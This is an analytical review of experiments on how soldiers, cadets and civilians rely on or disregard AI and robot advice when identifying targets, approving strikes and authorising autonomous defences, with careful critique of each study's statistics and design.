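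Participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and kept it in 98.8% of cases when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, little better than chance. In 61.9% of disagreements, the participant's final decision on whether to fire contradicted their first identification. For example, some fired at a place they had first thought held civilians. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

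People who were less confident in their first answer switched more often. Those who kept their answer after a disagreement had given it an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched. Switching did not make them more confident, as their average afterwards was 48. People whose first answer was wrong also switched more often than people whose first answer was right, so participants had some sense of when they were guessing, which limited how often they abandoned correct answers but did not prevent it.

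Participants who first identified civilians were less likely to change their identification when the robot disagreed than those who first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. If participants had identified enemies and civilians equally often, the robot's disagreement would have cancelled more strikes than it caused. Bad advice therefore had more influence when it favoured restraint, whereas much of the worry about automation bias concerns machines that lead people to kill. Some of the cancelled strikes, however, would have been against real enemies.

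The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. The researchers varied how human the adviser seemed. One group saw the animated humanoid, another saw a machine with cameras that spoke in the same voice, and the rest saw the same machine but received its verdicts as text. When the adviser disagreed, people reversed their identification in 67.3% of cases overall. The rates for the three groups were 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% respectively, so a human appearance or manner made very little difference.

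Accuracy in the second experiment fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the adviser disagreed, which is worse than guessing. That drop is hard to reconcile with the other results. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen only to about 45%, and the paper's analysis showed that people reversed right answers less often than wrong ones. These results are consistent only if first answers happened to be unusually accurate in the cases where the adviser disagreed. The reversal rate is therefore firmer evidence than the exact loss of accuracy.

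Judged by the robot's real accuracy, the participants' switching was automation bias. If two sources make independent errors, each identifies enemies and civilians equally well, and enemies and civilians are equally common, the better policy when the sources disagree is to follow the more accurate one. A participant who is right 72% of the time should therefore switch only if the robot is right more often than that. The robot was right half the time overall. When it disagreed with the participant, it was right about 28% of the time, because it could be right only if the participant was wrong.

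The participants did not know how accurate the machine was. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes the machine is better has good reason to switch, but nothing in the task supported that mistaken belief. People who rated the machine as more intelligent switched more, but they gave those ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

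### The same test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a less dramatic task and a much larger sample. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary.

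Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave feedback on each answer. Ten test rounds followed, in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. The aircraft's features were partly hidden in the five easier rounds, and a whole feature was hidden in the harder ones. After the participant's first answer, a "team member" usually recommended an identification, and the participant could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, there was no recommendation and no chance to change the answer.

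The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and whether its recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. With an AI adviser, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Participants who did better in practice switched less often on AI advice, from more than 25% of the time among those who got every practice round wrong to 18% among those with perfect scores.

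People changed their identification slightly more often for a human than for an AI when the source was well tested, but slightly more often for an AI when the source was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn speculate that people may prefer an unfinished algorithm to a partly trained analyst. A general preference for machines or for humans does not seem to explain both results.

The study's best-known finding is that people with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change their identification on an AI's advice. The researchers combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into an index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand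 it. In their account, novices are somewhat averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge rely on them too much, and experienced people rely on them about as much as they should.

Switching rates alone cannot support that account. They include switches to both right and wrong advice, so a 25% rate could reflect good judgement and a 16% rate could reflect stubbornness. An appendix to the paper separates switches that corrected a mistake from switches that introduced one. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI used the advice better, with the share of switches that corrected a mistake rising from about half to nearly 70% as background increased.

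The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. The study is good evidence that reliance varies with experience, but much weaker evidence about what experts do.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

Pressure to act fast could make soldiers rely on software more than the public does, or their training could make them more careful with it. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

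The researchers' main comparison uses the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because participants could check the advice there against the visible features. The researchers counted switching to an incorrect recommendation as automation bias, and failing to switch to a correct one as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed incorrect advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
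| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice, given that it was incorrect | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages understate how often people accepted a false recommendation when they received one. The 516 rounds include those with correct advice, in which nobody could make that mistake, so a cadet's chance of accepting a false recommendation was higher than 3.9%. The last row comes from a statistical model restricted to rounds with incorrect advice, and its estimates are about twice as high because about half the advice was incorrect. Cadets still made the error less than half as often as civilians.

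Even these estimates understate how persuasive the false advice was, because some of it matched a participant's own wrong first answer, so the participant could not switch to it. Cadets probably had fewer such rounds, since they were better at the task. If so, the true gap between cadets and civilians is wider than the table shows.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals in the table are too large for that. Each participant had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so the cadets would have received advice in about 524 rounds and the civilians in about 1,560, which is close to the totals in the table. If rounds with agreement are included,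 a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received correct advice and kept her answer would count as having rejected the advice.

Most of the cadets' apparent aversion to advice may have been agreement with it. If the advice was correct in half of their 516 rounds, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258 rounds. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 258. Correct advice would then have contradicted them in about 59 rounds, and they would have rejected it in about 30. This rough estimate could be well off, because the practice rounds had no time limit and the advice may not have been evenly split between correct and incorrect.

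The near-identical 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore poor evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people in both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, but that comparison has the same flaw. The finding on automation bias does not depend on that comparison.

### Do the cadets trust the right sources?

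Cadets were also more influenced than civilians by how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. They switched at nearly the same rate for AI and human advisers (6.5% and 6.1%). Civilians switched at nearly the same rate for well-tested and less-tested advisers (11.7% and 11.4%), and slightly more often for AI than for human advisers (12.1% and 11.1%).

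Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. It is sensible to consider how well a source has been tested before believing it, but the well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers chose correct and incorrect recommendations at random for both. The cadets responded to a description of testing without seeing any results, and a system can do badly in extensive tests.

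"Aversion" may be the wrong word for people's reluctance to follow the AI's advice. A person who dislikes algorithms should accept the same advice more readily from a human analyst, and neither group did. Cadets who kept their answers may simply have been confident in them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own judgement, but the small difference between human and AI advisers favours confidence as the explanation.

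### Was it the training?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the academy's teaching for the cadets' results. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they know they may have to use such systems in combat. However, Kahn and colleagues did not test the effect of this teaching by assigning some cadets to take the lessons and others to go without, and they say they cannot definitively prove the link.

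The two groups differed in many other ways. The academy selects its students. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries, and the published model does not adjust for nationality. The cadets also had less need of advice, because they were much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than chance.

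After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the cadets' odds of following incorrect advice were still only about 39% of the civilians'. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 81%, partly because cadets made only 20 such errors. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for practice scores probably removes only part of the difference in ability.

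The same model gives reason to doubt Defense One's preferred explanation, that knowing about AI protected the cadets from errors. If it did, people with more background in AI should have made fewer errors, but background made no detectable difference once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets' advantage may instead have come from general habits of checking, motivation or skill at the task.

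Timing also complicates the comparison. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but the experiment also measures willingness to believe an algorithm, which could have changed a good deal as people began to use chatbots every day. They might have come to trust AI more, or learned from its mistakes to trust it less. A civilian sample from 2025 would have shown whether this willingness had changed.

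Answers to the attitude questions fit the idea that cadets were more critical users. Cadets were more likely than civilians to see benefits in AI and also more likely to call it dangerous. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. These differences could reflect West Point's teaching or three more years of public experience with AI, and the study cannot separate the two.

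The cadets are not experienced officers and have not commanded troops under fire. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". About 55% of the cadets invited did not complete the survey. Identifying an aircraft is also a narrower task than approving a strike. Experiments with Israeli soldiers and officers examine strike approval directly.

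### Why the robot changed more minds

In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments, participants reversed 58% or 67% of their identifications when the machine disagreed. The rate in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey was only 23%, but it covers every round with advice, including those in which the adviser confirmed the participant's answer. This difference in what was counted explains most of the gap.

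The switching rates in the two sets of experiments can be compared by estimating how often participants in the aircraft task switched after a disagreement. The advice in that task was correct half the time regardless of what the participant had said, so it should have contradicted the participant in about half of the rounds. Hardly anyone in the drone experiments switched after the machine agreed with them. If the same was true in the aircraft task, nearly all the switching happened in the rounds with a disagreement, and the rate in those rounds was about double the published rate, which covers all rounds.

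| Participants | Published switching rate | Rounds it covers | Approximate rate after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 participants, drone task | 58.3% | Disagreements | 58% |
| 423 US adults, drone task | 67.3% | Disagreements | 67% |
| 9,000 adults, aircraft task | 23% | All with advice | 46% |
| 702 young civilians, aircraft task | 23% | All with advice | 46% |
| 236 cadets, aircraft task | 14% | All with advice | 28% |

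The last two rows use the summary statistics in Kahn and colleagues' paper. The paper's discussion of switching gives rates about half as high, 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets, without explaining the discrepancy. Cadets switched much less than civilians in both sets of figures, but the lower rates would make the gap between the aircraft and drone tasks larger.

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the remaining gap. In the drone task, the symbol had vanished, so looking at the photograph again could not settle the question, and people had only a fading memory to set against the machine's claim. Holbrook and colleagues had also tuned the difficulty so that participants would feel neither certain nor lost. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was in the picture. Similarly, if the captain can replay the drone footage, she can check the red box against it, but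 if the truck has passed behind a barn, she has to choose between the software's reading and her own memory.

The advisers also differed. The robot introduced itself as a partner, explained the task and agreed with the participant in a practice trial. The aircraft adviser was a line or two of text, which half the time included a warning that the adviser was still in testing. The robot's voice and gestures cannot explain much of the difference in results, because people still changed their answers in 65% of disagreements with the machine that gave its verdicts in text. The warning may have mattered more, at least for cadets, who changed their answers almost twice as often without it.

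Both tasks made participants commit to an answer before they saw any advice, but the captain's tablet might show her the red box before she has looked at the truck. She would then have no first answer to defend, and these experiments did not test how readily people accept a machine's answer in that situation. They also provide little evidence about how people respond to a blank screen. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect errors of omission.

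The advice in all these experiments was right only half the time, so it was useless for choosing between two answers. A cadet who identifies 77% of aircraft correctly would do best to ignore it. The experiments can therefore show people relying too much on a bad machine, as civilians in particular often did, but they are poorly suited to showing people relying too little on a good one. To measure that error, researchers would need to give participants an adviser that is clearly more accurate than they are, show them its record, and count how often they still overrule it.

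## Do soldiers and officers approve strikes and weapons that rely on AI?

A person can accept a machine's identification of a target and still decide not to attack it. The captain could agree that the truck is armed but hold fire because there are children on the road behind it. The aircraft experiments asked participants only to identify aircraft, and the people who fired missiles in the drone experiments were students and other civilians. Other researchers have asked military personnel about the use of force.

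The studies differ in how closely their questions and tasks resemble authorising a strike. Some ask officers how much they trust a weapon or whether they support adopting it, which officers can answer without picturing a particular target. Others describe a strike and ask for approval, or put people in a simulation where they pull a trigger or set the rules for firing. A wrong decision in any of these studies does not cause deaths or end a career.

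### Israeli personnel and the source of a recommendation

The largest study of strike approval comes from Israel. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2025) examined whether military personnel would more readily follow AI or human analysts. Personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or to human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would be accountable for its errors.

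*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who judged proposed strikes based on intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The AI system was a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. These details come from the paper's abstract, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*.

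Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest for strikes that would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

In the aircraft task, by contrast, cadets and civilians followed human and AI advisers about equally often. The stakes may explain the difference, since participants who approve a strike are agreeing to kill people, even if only hypothetically, while misidentifying an aircraft on a screen is just a mistake in a quiz.

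The larger gap at high collateral damage does not necessarily mean that people trust AI less when more is at stake. Suppose some officers believe that human analysts' targets are right 85% of the time and the software's 75%. Let *D* be the harm to bystanders, which a strike causes whether or not the target is the right one. An officer should then approve if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *D*, so the threshold becomes

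*p*\* = (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* equals *C* and there are no bystanders, the threshold is 50% and the officers approve both strikes. If *D* is 0.6*B*, the threshold is 80% and they approve only the strike that human analysts proposed. The officers' opinion of the software is the same in both cases but affects their decision only in the second.

If analysts really are right more often than the software, officers' preference for the analysts' recommendations is sensible and not algorithm aversion. Officers with this preference may still rely too much on the software. Suppose 70 of every 100 strikes proposed by each source are sound, and officers approve 95 of the analysts' strikes and 85 of the software's. They would still approve at least 15 unsound strikes recommended by the software. Comparing approval rates between the two sources cannot detect these errors.

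The researchers also tested whether explanations help. According to a reader of the paper who commented under Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each proposed strike. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. The abstract says only that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

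A smaller gap is an improvement only if people approve more sound strikes or fewer unsound ones. In the older experiment with slides of camouflaged soldiers, explaining the aid's errors to students made them rely on it more, even when its accuracy did not justify that. The captain's tablet might list three reasons for the red box: a straight edge, two warm shapes and a report of a mortar crew. She could then notice that the report is forty minutes old and discount it. But she might also find three weak reasons more convincing than the 80% figure alone, even though the software had already included all three in that figure.

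The same commenter reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Technological literacy predicted participants' level of certainty. As the commenter describes them, the first three traits predict approval of strikes in general, so they are not evidence of who trusts AI.

Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations. The contrast between sources is its firmest result, because the experiment held the rest of the scenario constant. The approval rates are a poor guide to what the same people would do in an operations room, since people who know that academics are studying their judgement may take more care than people with a long queue of targets. Press reports describe Israeli operators in Gaza approving AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds.

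Officers could be reluctant to approve AI-generated targets and still approve many more strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the targets from the human-led process and only half of those from the AI system, they would approve 90 strikes a year with the former and about 9,100 with the latter.

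### Australian trainees with a trigger

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied the decision to fire rather than the approval of a proposal. They tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Most were in their third year, and almost half had completed a university course in military ethics. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance patrol with a remote-controlled weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. They watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds each, steered a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

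The clips showed volunteers acting out two situations. In the first, a stranger in military or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera, comes out of a cabin and approaches a member of the patrol. In the second, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walks past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and correct or incorrect object labels that imitated the output of Athena AI, an object-recognition product. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned them that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

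The labels had no statistically significant effect on how often the trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they could see for themselves. The researchers conclude that under-reliance on AI, or even active disregard of it, may be a problem alongside the over-reliance that most writers worry about.

What the trainees saw often misled them. The table shows rates of correct decisions, calculated from the published estimates by treating the statistical model as an ordinary logistic regression and averaging over the other variables.

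| Clips | Image resolution | Correct when the person had a weapon | Correct when the person had a camera or phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger leaves a cabin | Higher | 93% | 29% |
| Stranger leaves a cabin | Lower | 82% | 14% |
| Stranger walks past | Higher | 96% | 94% |
| Stranger walks past | Lower | 98% | 87% |

On these figures, the trainees shot most of the people who came out of the cabin with a camera. Someone raising a camera may look much like someone taking aim. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these mistakes if the trainees had been less confident in their own eyes.

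It was still reasonable for the trainees to ignore the labels, because half the labels in the full set of scenarios were false and the researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong. The labels were therefore as useless as the advice in the aircraft and drone experiments, and the study cannot show whether the trainees would also have ignored labels that were usually accurate.

The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the cabin clips at higher resolution, the estimated effect of an accurate label, compared with the average clip, was zero, with a standard error of 0.21. If trainees would otherwise make the right decision half the time, this estimate is consistent with a success rate of about 40% to 60% with an accurate label. In the same clips at lower resolution, trainees' estimated performance was best with false labels, almost certainly by chance. In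 the other series, trainees were right so often that labels could have improved their performance only slightly.

Clicking a mouse to fire is closer to real behaviour than rating trust, because the trainees had to decide when to fire as well as whether to. Their task was more like that of a gunner with a live picture than that of an officer at headquarters who has only the software's summary. The labels also only named objects, such as "rifle", so a gunner would still have to judge hostile intent, whereas the captain's tablet displays a recommendation to attack.

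### Setting the rules for an autonomous defence

Activating an automatic defence is a broader decision than taking a single shot. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 48 teams, made up of 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, to make that decision. The researchers wanted to compare people with language models, but the human games are useful evidence on their own.

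The teams played senior officials advising the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026. Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group near Taiwan. The group's commander asked for permission to use a new AI defence system, which had passed its tests but had never operated in a crisis. According to the briefing, crews were overstretched, existing defences could not respond fast enough, and combat effectiveness would rise by 25–30% if the system ran without human involvement. The president's priorities were, in order, protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation.

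Teams could combine several orders. They could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person fired, or leave both to people. They could also order the ships to fire at any Chinese vessel that came close, to hold fire unless fired upon, to hold fire unless the president approved, or to hold fire at all costs.

The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, and told others 95–99%. They also varied whether the crew had only basic training on the system or a lot of practice in realistic conditions. Neither the stated accuracy nor the training had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices.

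Teams did not restrict the weaker system more, even though it made at least three times as many errors. A low base rate may be one reason. Suppose only 5 of 100 nearby boats are about to attack. If a system correctly identifies 80% of the attackers and 80% of the other boats, its alerts would be correct just 17% of the time. If it correctly identifies 97% of each, they would be correct 63% of the time. A team that requires alerts to be correct at least 75% of the time should refuse automatic fire in both cases.

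The study also had too few teams to rule out a substantial response to accuracy, though it does rule out a drastic one. If 24 teams saw each accuracy figure, the share that chose automatic fire could have differed by as much as 28 percentage points between the two groups without the difference being statistically significant.

Simulated teams run on three OpenAI models, all since superseded, were more likely than the human teams to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. Teams run on two of the three models were also more likely to choose AI targeting with human firing.

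In the second move, the president has authorised the system regardless of what each team advised. It opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy casualties. The teams then choose among diplomatic, economic and military responses to China. The options do not include switching the system off or putting a person back in control of firing, so the game cannot show whether a false engagement makes people less willing to use the weapon again.

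Of all these studies, the wargame comes closest to a decision to activate an autonomous weapon. The players argued as a group, with incomplete information and competing priorities, much as real advisers would. But they only advised the president, who made the decision. Someone who must sign the order alone might be more cautious, or might feel more pressure to protect the crews.

### What American officers want before they trust a system

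Accuracy did matter when Lushenko asked officers about their trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the survey, conducted in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. An earlier Modern War Institute article on the same survey, *Trust but verify*, gives the sample as nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. Lushenko did not select the officers to represent the armed forces as a whole.

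The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate profiles whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. Officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Each read nine descriptions of such a technology and its results, and rated their trust in each technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.11 equals a little under half a point on the original scale.

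| Feature | Comparison | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Oversight | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Purpose | Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 (weaker evidence) |
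| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other users | Allies, partners or adversaries | No clear effect |

The ninth feature was the number of American soldiers that the technology saved. Average trust was 0.58 when it saved the fewest.

Officers trusted technology under shared control most, at 0.68 on average, and trusted it less under full autonomy or purely manual operation. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was to carry out strikes. One officer wrote that a strike system with no human to hold accountable would need to be more than 95% accurate. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI would be a big part of the future.

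Officers evidently preferred some oversight to none, but the ratings do not show that it mattered much who provided it. Average trust was 0.67 under international oversight and 0.66 under American oversight, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence for Lushenko's emphasis on international regulation is therefore thin.

He also describes the officers as sceptical, although most of the averages he reports indicate mild trust. They lie between about 0.58 and 0.70, above the midpoint of 0.5. Only the highest level of civilian deaths brought average trust below the midpoint, to 0.47.

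Civilian deaths had almost three times the effect of precision, which limits what the survey can show about authorisation. The officers rated the technology knowing how many people it had killed and saved. A commander deciding whether to activate a weapon knows neither number and has to infer both from facts such as the weapon's precision and where it will operate. The survey also varied each feature independently, so any level of precision could appear with any number of deaths. Lushenko acknowledges that some combinations were unrealistic, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

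Some officers' comments show how they weighed civilian deaths against soldiers' deaths. One accepted civilian casualties if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers". This officer treats *C* and *B* as equal when one life is at stake on each side, which gives a decision threshold of 50%.

The survey and the wargame may have produced different results on accuracy partly because they presented it differently. Officers in the survey rated nine systems in a row and could compare their precision, while each wargame team saw a single figure with nothing to compare it to. Most commanders in the field, like the wargame teams, will have one system and one test result, so the survey probably exaggerates how strongly they would respond to a better figure.

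Despite the article's title, the scenario describes a technology that ground forces use in battle, and officers do not advise on strategy in it. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, but the survey is better evidence of attitudes to AI-enabled weapons than to AI used in strategic decisions. He also points out that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

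Age or experience may matter as well. In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future American officers, completed the same survey. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially those that contributed a lot to the mission. West Point cadets accepted false advice less often than civilians did. This is compatible with the survey result because it compares cadets with the public rather than with senior officers.

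### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the two colleges in the same month, which asked officers about support as well as trust. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four described AI used for either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the war, with either a human or a machine overseeing it. The fifth was a baseline that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

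Officers disliked the idea of a machine in charge of strategy. Their trust was 18.8% lower than the baseline group's, and their support was 18.3% lower. When humans oversaw the strategic use of AI, trust was 10.5% lower than the baseline.

The results for tactical decisions under machine oversight were less consistent. Lushenko calls this "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs human soldiers. Officers supported it more than the other three kinds of AI-enabled warfare, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it, a gap Lushenko calls a "trust paradox".

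He attributes it to military culture. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, he argues that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their superiors keep telling them that AI will transform war and preserve America's advantage. The experiment did not vary that pressure, so this explanation is a conjecture.

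It can also be rational to support a technology without trusting it. In the experiment, trust meant the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. Support depends on what else is available and on what the enemy might do in the meantime. Suppose mortar shells are falling on the convoy and a new automatic interceptor stops only 60% of them. The captain cannot trust it to stop the next shell, but she should still take it if the alternative stops none. She could reasonably give it 2 out of 5 for trust and 5 out of 5 for support.

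Fear of falling behind may add to that support. Officers who believed that other countries' use of AI forces the United States to adopt it too also reported more trust in it. This is odd, because another country's adoption does not make an American system more reliable. When Lushenko randomly varied who else used the AI in the conjoint experiment, the change had no clear effect on trust. Officers who worry about an arms race may already be more enthusiastic about AI, and their trust ratings may partly reflect that enthusiasm.

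Neither rating measures authorisation. An officer who supports adopting a weapon is considering the whole force over several years, whereas a commander who authorises its use is considering a particular place and time. The same person could recommend that the army buy the captain's armed drone and then refuse to activate it on a market day. An officer who distrusts the drone may still activate it because headquarters has issued it and expects results.

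Earlier research on remotely piloted drones suggests that such hesitation can appear when the danger is greatest. The Modern War Institute article describes a 2017 survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald of American troops responsible for coordinating air strikes with ground forces. When soldiers on the ground were under fire, these troops trusted aircraft with a pilot on board more than drones. Some drone operators disputed the findings. By then the armed forces had been flying armed drones for well over a decade, but years of official support had not given the people who called in strikes as much confidence in drones as in piloted aircraft.

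## What pushes people to refuse, and what pushes them to approve?

An officer who refuses to act on a warning with an 80% chance of being right may have good reasons to require 90%. She may also doubt the 80% figure, or fear the inquiry that would follow a mistake. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish between these motives. Psychologists have studied such pressures one at a time, usually with students and in settings far from war. Each could change the officer's estimate of *p*, the weight she gives to *C* or *B*, or the options she considers.

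### Harm done and harm allowed

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill. The opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one ending the player recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it unprompted. Sixty-five percent of the students rated the silence as less immoral. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet, 68% rated the silence as less immoral.

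Most of the students who made this distinction in the tennis story said the player did more to cause the illness when he spoke. The captain might likewise think that she had caused a farmer's death, but that the mortar crew had caused the convoy's losses.

Later studies have also found omission bias. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2020 replication with 313 people. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, so omission bias may affect how other people judge the captain more than it affects her own choice, unless she considers their judgement when choosing.

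Another of the 1991 experiments is closer to authorisation because people rated their own options. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In 13% of comparisons, participants preferred to do nothing. Someone who refuses this treatment counts harm from acting as at least a third worse than the same harm from not acting. If the captain weighed harms this way when *B* equals *C*, her threshold would rise from 50% to at least 57%. In the other 87% of comparisons, any such bias was too small to make people prefer inaction.

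Spranca and colleagues call this a bias because they think the difference between acting and not acting does not matter morally in itself when intentions and consequences are the same. Haque disagrees because he thinks killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. A captain who raises her threshold for this reason is applying a moral view that many people share, and the experiments cannot show that she is wrong.

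None of these participants were soldiers, and soldiers may answer differently. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment in which people played a deployed commander deciding whether to let civilians fleeing shelling into a military camp. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants kept the refugees out. Training and a sense of mission can evidently change which choice seems natural. A sentry ordered to protect a convoy may be less inclined than a student filling in a questionnaire to see holding fire as doing nothing.

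The direction of the bias should also depend on what happens if the operator does nothing. The captain's tablet attacks only if she approves. If the software instead fired unless she pressed a stop button, letting it fire would be the omission, and the same dislike of acting could lead her to allow an attack she would not have ordered.

### Unknown odds

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) examined situations in which reasonable people refuse to treat unknown odds like known ones. Suppose a player chooses one of two bowls and wins by drawing a blue chip from it. One bowl is half blue and half red, and the other holds an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people choose the bowl with the known mixture, even for a smaller prize, according to *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?*, a study of the brain activity behind such choices.

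Many people also choose the known bowl when red wins. No single estimate of the probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who prefers the known bowl for blue must think the unknown bowl has less than a 50% chance of giving blue. If they also prefer the known bowl for red, they must think the unknown bowl's chance of giving red is also below 50%, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

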